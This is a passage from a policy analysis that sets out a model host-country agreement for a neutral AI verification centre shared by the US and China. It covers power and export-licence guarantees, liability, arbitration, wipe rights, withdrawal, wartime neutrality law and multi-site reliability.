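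The model agreement would copy Austria's promise of priority electricity for the nuclear test-ban organisation and add protection against the host deliberately cutting the power. Three racks would use about 168 megawatt-hours in two weeks, which generators could produce from roughly 45,000 litres of diesel stored on site. Switzerland would have to announce planned outages 30 days ahead, and the director could postpone each outage once. Two separate companies would provide network connections, and the host could not slow or cut only one rival's traffic.

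Austria's promise of free movement for equipment would not be enough for AI chips, because American export rules also cover them. The United States would have to promise in the same treaty to license an agreed list of chips, spares and software updates for as long as the agreement lasted, and China would make a matching promise. If either country then delayed licensing without explanation, the other could take it to arbitration as a breach.

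Two inspection teams that distrust each other also have to approve new hardware. If they examined a chip one after the other, whichever team had it last could tamper with it. Harack and colleagues propose a shared hardware verification facility where both teams test the equipment together. A receiving room at the centre could serve as this facility, although tests there wouldn't reveal sabotage built in by the manufacturer.

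Switzerland would reasonably worry about fire, wiring and what the tenants were doing. Luxembourg has to take Estonia's word about what Estonia is doing there. The model agreement would place the generators, transformers and cooling plant outside the inviolable rooms, and Swiss inspectors could visit this equipment twice a year. Inside the rooms, an engineer acceptable to both rivals would complete the host's safety checklist.

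The host would also receive daily totals of power use and network traffic. These would reveal an undisclosed expansion, such as from three racks to thirty, but not what the racks were doing. According to Harack and colleagues, even detailed power readings don't yet reliably reveal the type of work.

Switzerland's agreement with the Global Fund has a security clause that allows it to take "precautions", and it would probably still want some version of that clause in an agreement to host the centre. A safer version would let Switzerland order the centre to stop work and seal the rooms for up to 14 days, without entering them or removing anything. Switzerland could abuse this power to delay a result, but a delay does much less harm than a search.

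### Liability, arbitration and the Security Council

Ordinary claims can be handled without letting claimants seize the servers. Insurance would cover road accidents and injured workers, and a contractor with an unpaid bill could go to arbitration and collect from a cash deposit. This arrangement follows the Global Fund's duty to offer claimants a remedy.

Switzerland could promise to pay to replace any chips its officials compromised. All 216 chips in three racks would cost around $7 million, at about $500,000 for 16 Nvidia H100s. But a leading model may be worth billions, and no small country would sensibly accept unlimited liability for its theft. The agreement would therefore cap the host's liability at the cost of new hardware and a move to another site. If a rival's own employee stole the model, that rival would be responsible.

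The parties would name three arbitrators on the day they signed, because even Estonia's relatively quick procedure allows three months before an outsider fills a vacancy. One of the three would always be on call and could issue a binding interim order within 72 hours. Until the order was issued, nobody could enter the site or remove or switch off equipment. Austria's agreement has a similar but narrower rule, under which the organisation's regulations prevail while a dispute is pending.

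Under the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, if the President of the International Court of Justice is a national of either country, the power to appoint arbitrators passes to the Vice-President or, if the Vice-President is also ineligible, to the next most senior eligible judge. The model agreement would similarly exclude nationals of the host and both rivals.

A Security Council resolution could bind countries that never signed the treaty, as resolution 1192 did for the Lockerbie trial. It could order every UN member, including any with sanctions on one of the rivals, to let the centre's staff, parts, data and payments through. Obligations under the UN Charter override those under other treaties, so the order would also prevail over conflicting EU rules.

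Such a resolution would need both rivals and the other three permanent members to support it or abstain. It would then be hard to undo, because either rival could veto its repeal, so it should have no expiry date. The Council could not realistically punish the United States or China for ignoring the resolution, but it would give a bank or a cooling contractor a much better answer to a threat of sanctions.

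### The right to wipe

Harack and colleagues suggest a right to wipe, which would let either side, without the other's consent, erase or even destroy every device that can hold data. That makes sense if soldiers are breaking into the site, but a party facing an adverse finding could also use it to end the case.

A dishonest Prover could tell when to wipe the machines to avoid being caught. It has to supply the records for each segment of training that the centre picks at random, so it knows immediately if the sample includes a false one. If the centre samples 3,200 segments and 0.1% of the records are false, the Prover has about a 4% chance of escaping detection. If it could wipe the machines after a bad sample and get a new one, that chance would rise to about 8% with one wipe and 37% with ten.

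The remedy is to keep the same draw after a wipe. Before the Prover learned which segments had been chosen, the centre would deposit commitments to the list and to the Verifier's test questions in several other countries. It would also deposit each sealed result as it finished the segment. A wipe would then destroy the secrets but leave a record of what remained to be checked, and the centre would resume work where it had stopped.

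The agreement should also penalise a party that wipes the machines. If a party deliberately destroys evidence, courts in many countries may assume that the evidence was unfavourable to it. A Prover that wiped the machines would have 14 days from the opening of a replacement site, named in advance, to submit the same records there. If it did so, its only penalty would be paying for the hardware. Otherwise, the centre would record the segments as failed.

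This rule avoids an argument about whether the site was really attacked. An honest Prover still has the originals at home, so it can comply whatever the reason for the wipe. The agreement would also have to allow a check on the Prover's own territory as a last resort. After a real attack, the Prover might understandably object that it no longer trusts any foreign site, but accepting that excuse would again let a Prover use a wipe to avoid verification.

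The Verifier could also abuse the right, for instance to delay a competitor's model that was about to pass. If it wiped the machines, it would have the same 14 days to reload its tests. After that, the model would receive provisional approval.

In the stricter scheme, a finished model stays locked until the Verifier releases the key. A Prover would gain little by wiping, because it still couldn't use the model. The Verifier would gain a lot by delaying, so the penalty on the Verifier would matter more.

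### Leaving the agreement

A host for two rivals should give at least three years' notice before withdrawing, a year more than Luxembourg must give Estonia, because finding another country that both rivals accept could take longer than building the site.

The rivals themselves would probably insist on a quicker exit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union required six. Six months seems realistic. In discussing who should control the licences for AI chips, Harack and colleagues point out that letting members leave without losing anything may make an agreement easier to sign but also makes it more fragile.

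Open cases would continue after the Prover gave notice of withdrawal. The centre would finish every check on records that the Prover had committed to before giving notice, and the Prover would have to keep those records for two more years. If the Prover refused to cooperate, the centre couldn't force it to answer, but would publish a list of the unanswered questions. The Prover could then no longer claim that its departure was unrelated to the dispute.

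Destroying all the hardware that had ever held secrets would be simpler than returning it, because someone would have to check that a chip going to Beijing contained no trace of an American model. Both sides would first delete their encryption keys, which makes the stored data unreadable, and then watch a machine shred the drives and circuit boards, leaving the host with an empty building. Destroying about $7 million of chips, or newer ones at several times that price, would cost less than a dispute over custody. It would also avoid the need for US government permission to send American chips to China.

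If a rival's government collapsed, or both rivals recalled their staff without instructions, Switzerland would guard the sealed rooms for 90 days. It would then let the neutral director destroy the contents while arbitrators watched. Luxembourg must keep Estonia's archives until a legal representative appears. That rule suits a country's only surviving land registry, but a Prover has its own copy of its model and would want the copy in Geneva destroyed.

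None of this works for a site that also does ordinary AI work. Nobody would shred billions of dollars' worth of chips, so negotiators would have to decide in advance who would get them and how to clean them. And at a site of any size, watching one copy being deleted doesn't prove that nobody made another.

### If there is a war

A war between the United States and China would probably end the checks, whatever the law allowed. While the centre was running, either country would be more likely to fight a third country than each other. Switzerland would then have to decide whether hosting an American or Chinese computer was compatible with its neutrality.

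The main treaty on the subject is the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), written for wars on land. Article 1 makes neutral territory inviolable. Several other articles deal with the communications equipment of the time:

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 3 | Countries at war may not build a radio station or similar apparatus on neutral territory to communicate with their forces. They may not use one they built there before the war for purely military purposes, unless it was open for public messages. |
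| 5 | The neutral must not allow this on its territory. |
| 8 | The neutral need not stop either side from using telegraph or telephone cables, or radio equipment, that belongs to the neutral or to private owners. |
| 9 | If the neutral does restrict such use, it must treat both sides equally and make private owners do the same. |
| 10 | A neutral that resists violations by force does not commit a hostile act. |

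Under Article 20, the Convention applies only if every country in the war is a party. Many of its rules also bind states as customary law, though lawyers disagree about how strictly.

A verification cluster fits awkwardly into this scheme. It is not a radio station and its purpose is to check an agreement, but it is a foreign government's computer, closed to the public, with an encrypted connection home. If American staff used it to plan missile strikes, that would be very close to what Article 3 forbids. An enemy with no inspectors in the building could reasonably ask how anyone knew this wasn't happening.

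Lawyers extend the old neutrality rules to computers by analogy with the telegraph. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) found no case in which a state had publicly claimed that a cyber operation violated its neutrality, so courts and governments have barely tested the analogy. *Neutrality*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, collects governments' official positions. Switzerland and Austria hold that countries at war may not run cyber operations connected with the war from installations on neutral territory. Austria and France accept that data may pass through a neutral country's networks. Israel doubts whether the rule that neutral territory is inviolable applies to computers in this form.

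Austria also accepts a duty to stop military activity that it knows about or should have known about. That duty is hard to reconcile with a promise never to enter the server room. If a neutral country fails to act, the injured country may be entitled to use force against the equipment, according to the Tallinn Manual, an influential legal guide to cyber operations.

The limits on outgoing data that protect the Prover's secrets also make the centre nearly useless to an army, because a room that releases only one yes or no per case can't guide missiles or relay orders. The agreement could require the third party's operators to certify to the host every week that those limits were working and that the clusters had run only approved programs. If a certificate didn't arrive, Switzerland could suspend the work. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* suggests suspension clauses for other technical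 cooperation that might compromise a neutral in wartime.

With those safeguards, a neutral country could probably keep the centre running while one rival fought a third country. It is less certain that it would treat both rivals fairly. Some scholars think neutrality has become optional, so a state may help the victim of an illegal attack. Tang (2026) argues instead in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* that every state outside a war must be neutral by default unless duties under the UN Charter take precedence. If the first view is right, Switzerland could lawfully refuse to service an aggressor's cluster. China would be unwise to assume that Tang's view will prevail.

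The host agreement should therefore explicitly require equal treatment. Article 9 already requires it for communications, and Italy and the Netherlands apply the same principle to computer systems. If Switzerland cut China's connection but left the American one working during a war involving China, it would break the rule as those two governments read it. However, general trade sanctions fall outside Article 9, and Austria says that EU foreign policy partly overrides its duties as a neutral. A binding Security Council decision would override the neutral duties of both Switzerland and Austria.

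War may cut off practical access to the centre while its legal protections are still in force. During the First World War, Switzerland censored international telegrams and banned ciphers for everyone except governments and foreign embassies. Britain cut Germany's transatlantic cable and slowed Swedish telegraph traffic after discovering that Sweden was forwarding German messages. Telegrams to and from Switzerland fell by 29% between 1913 and 1915–17. The agreement should guarantee encrypted communication and couriers in wartime, and the centre should be able to finish a check using only the people and records already in the building.

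An attacker could lawfully strike the centre only if the centre made an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) says this depends on what the facility is doing at the time. Having once trained a military model is not enough to make it a target, according to Just Security. If a data centre serves both soldiers and civilians, the United States and Israel regard the whole building as a target, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross would require the attacker to weigh the damage to its civilian parts.

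Renting out idle chips would be a bad idea because it would weaken the centre's immunity from creditors, and because one military customer could turn the centre into a target. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that countries might feel compelled to strike data centres far from the fighting. A strike on Geneva ought to be less likely because it would also be an attack on a neutral country. But Iran struck the Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, which brought both countries into an armed conflict with it.

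If the two rivals went to war with each other, the model agreement would stop new checks automatically. Each side would delete its keys and send its staff home, and the host would guard the sealed rooms. The commitments would remain in other countries, so the rivals could resume the unfinished checks after the war if they still wanted an agreement.

### How much do extra sites help?

Suppose there are three sites in three countries, and the rivals accept a result only if two sites produce it. Each host has a 10% chance of being unavailable in a given year, whether because of a war, a seizure or a visa dispute. If the causes are unrelated, the system fails when exactly two sites are down or all three are:

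3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The chance of failure is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single site. But some causes, such as American sanctions or a change in the chip rules, would stop all three sites together. If each host's total risk stays at 10% but some of it comes from a shared cause, the benefit shrinks quickly:

| Chance of a shared cause that stops all three | Chance that fewer than two sites work |
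|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 8% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |

In the last row, three sites are no more reliable than one. If every site depended on the same chip supplier, and losing that supplier were the main danger, building in Singapore as well as Geneva would add almost no reliability. A large stock of spares, or a site with different chips, would help more than a site in another country.

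Extra sites also create more places for secrets to leak, and a leak, unlike an outage, is permanent. If each site that receives a model has a 2% chance of leaking it, sending the model to two sites raises the risk to about 4%, and sending it to three raises the risk to nearly 6%.

Using one site at a time would probably be better, with the other two kept guarded, inspected and empty of secrets. The three clusters inside the active site would already check each other's calculations. If the causes of loss were unrelated, the chance of losing all three sites would be only 0.1%, but a 5% risk shared by all of them would raise it to 5%. A model would go to a second country only if the first site failed or one of the rivals contested its result.
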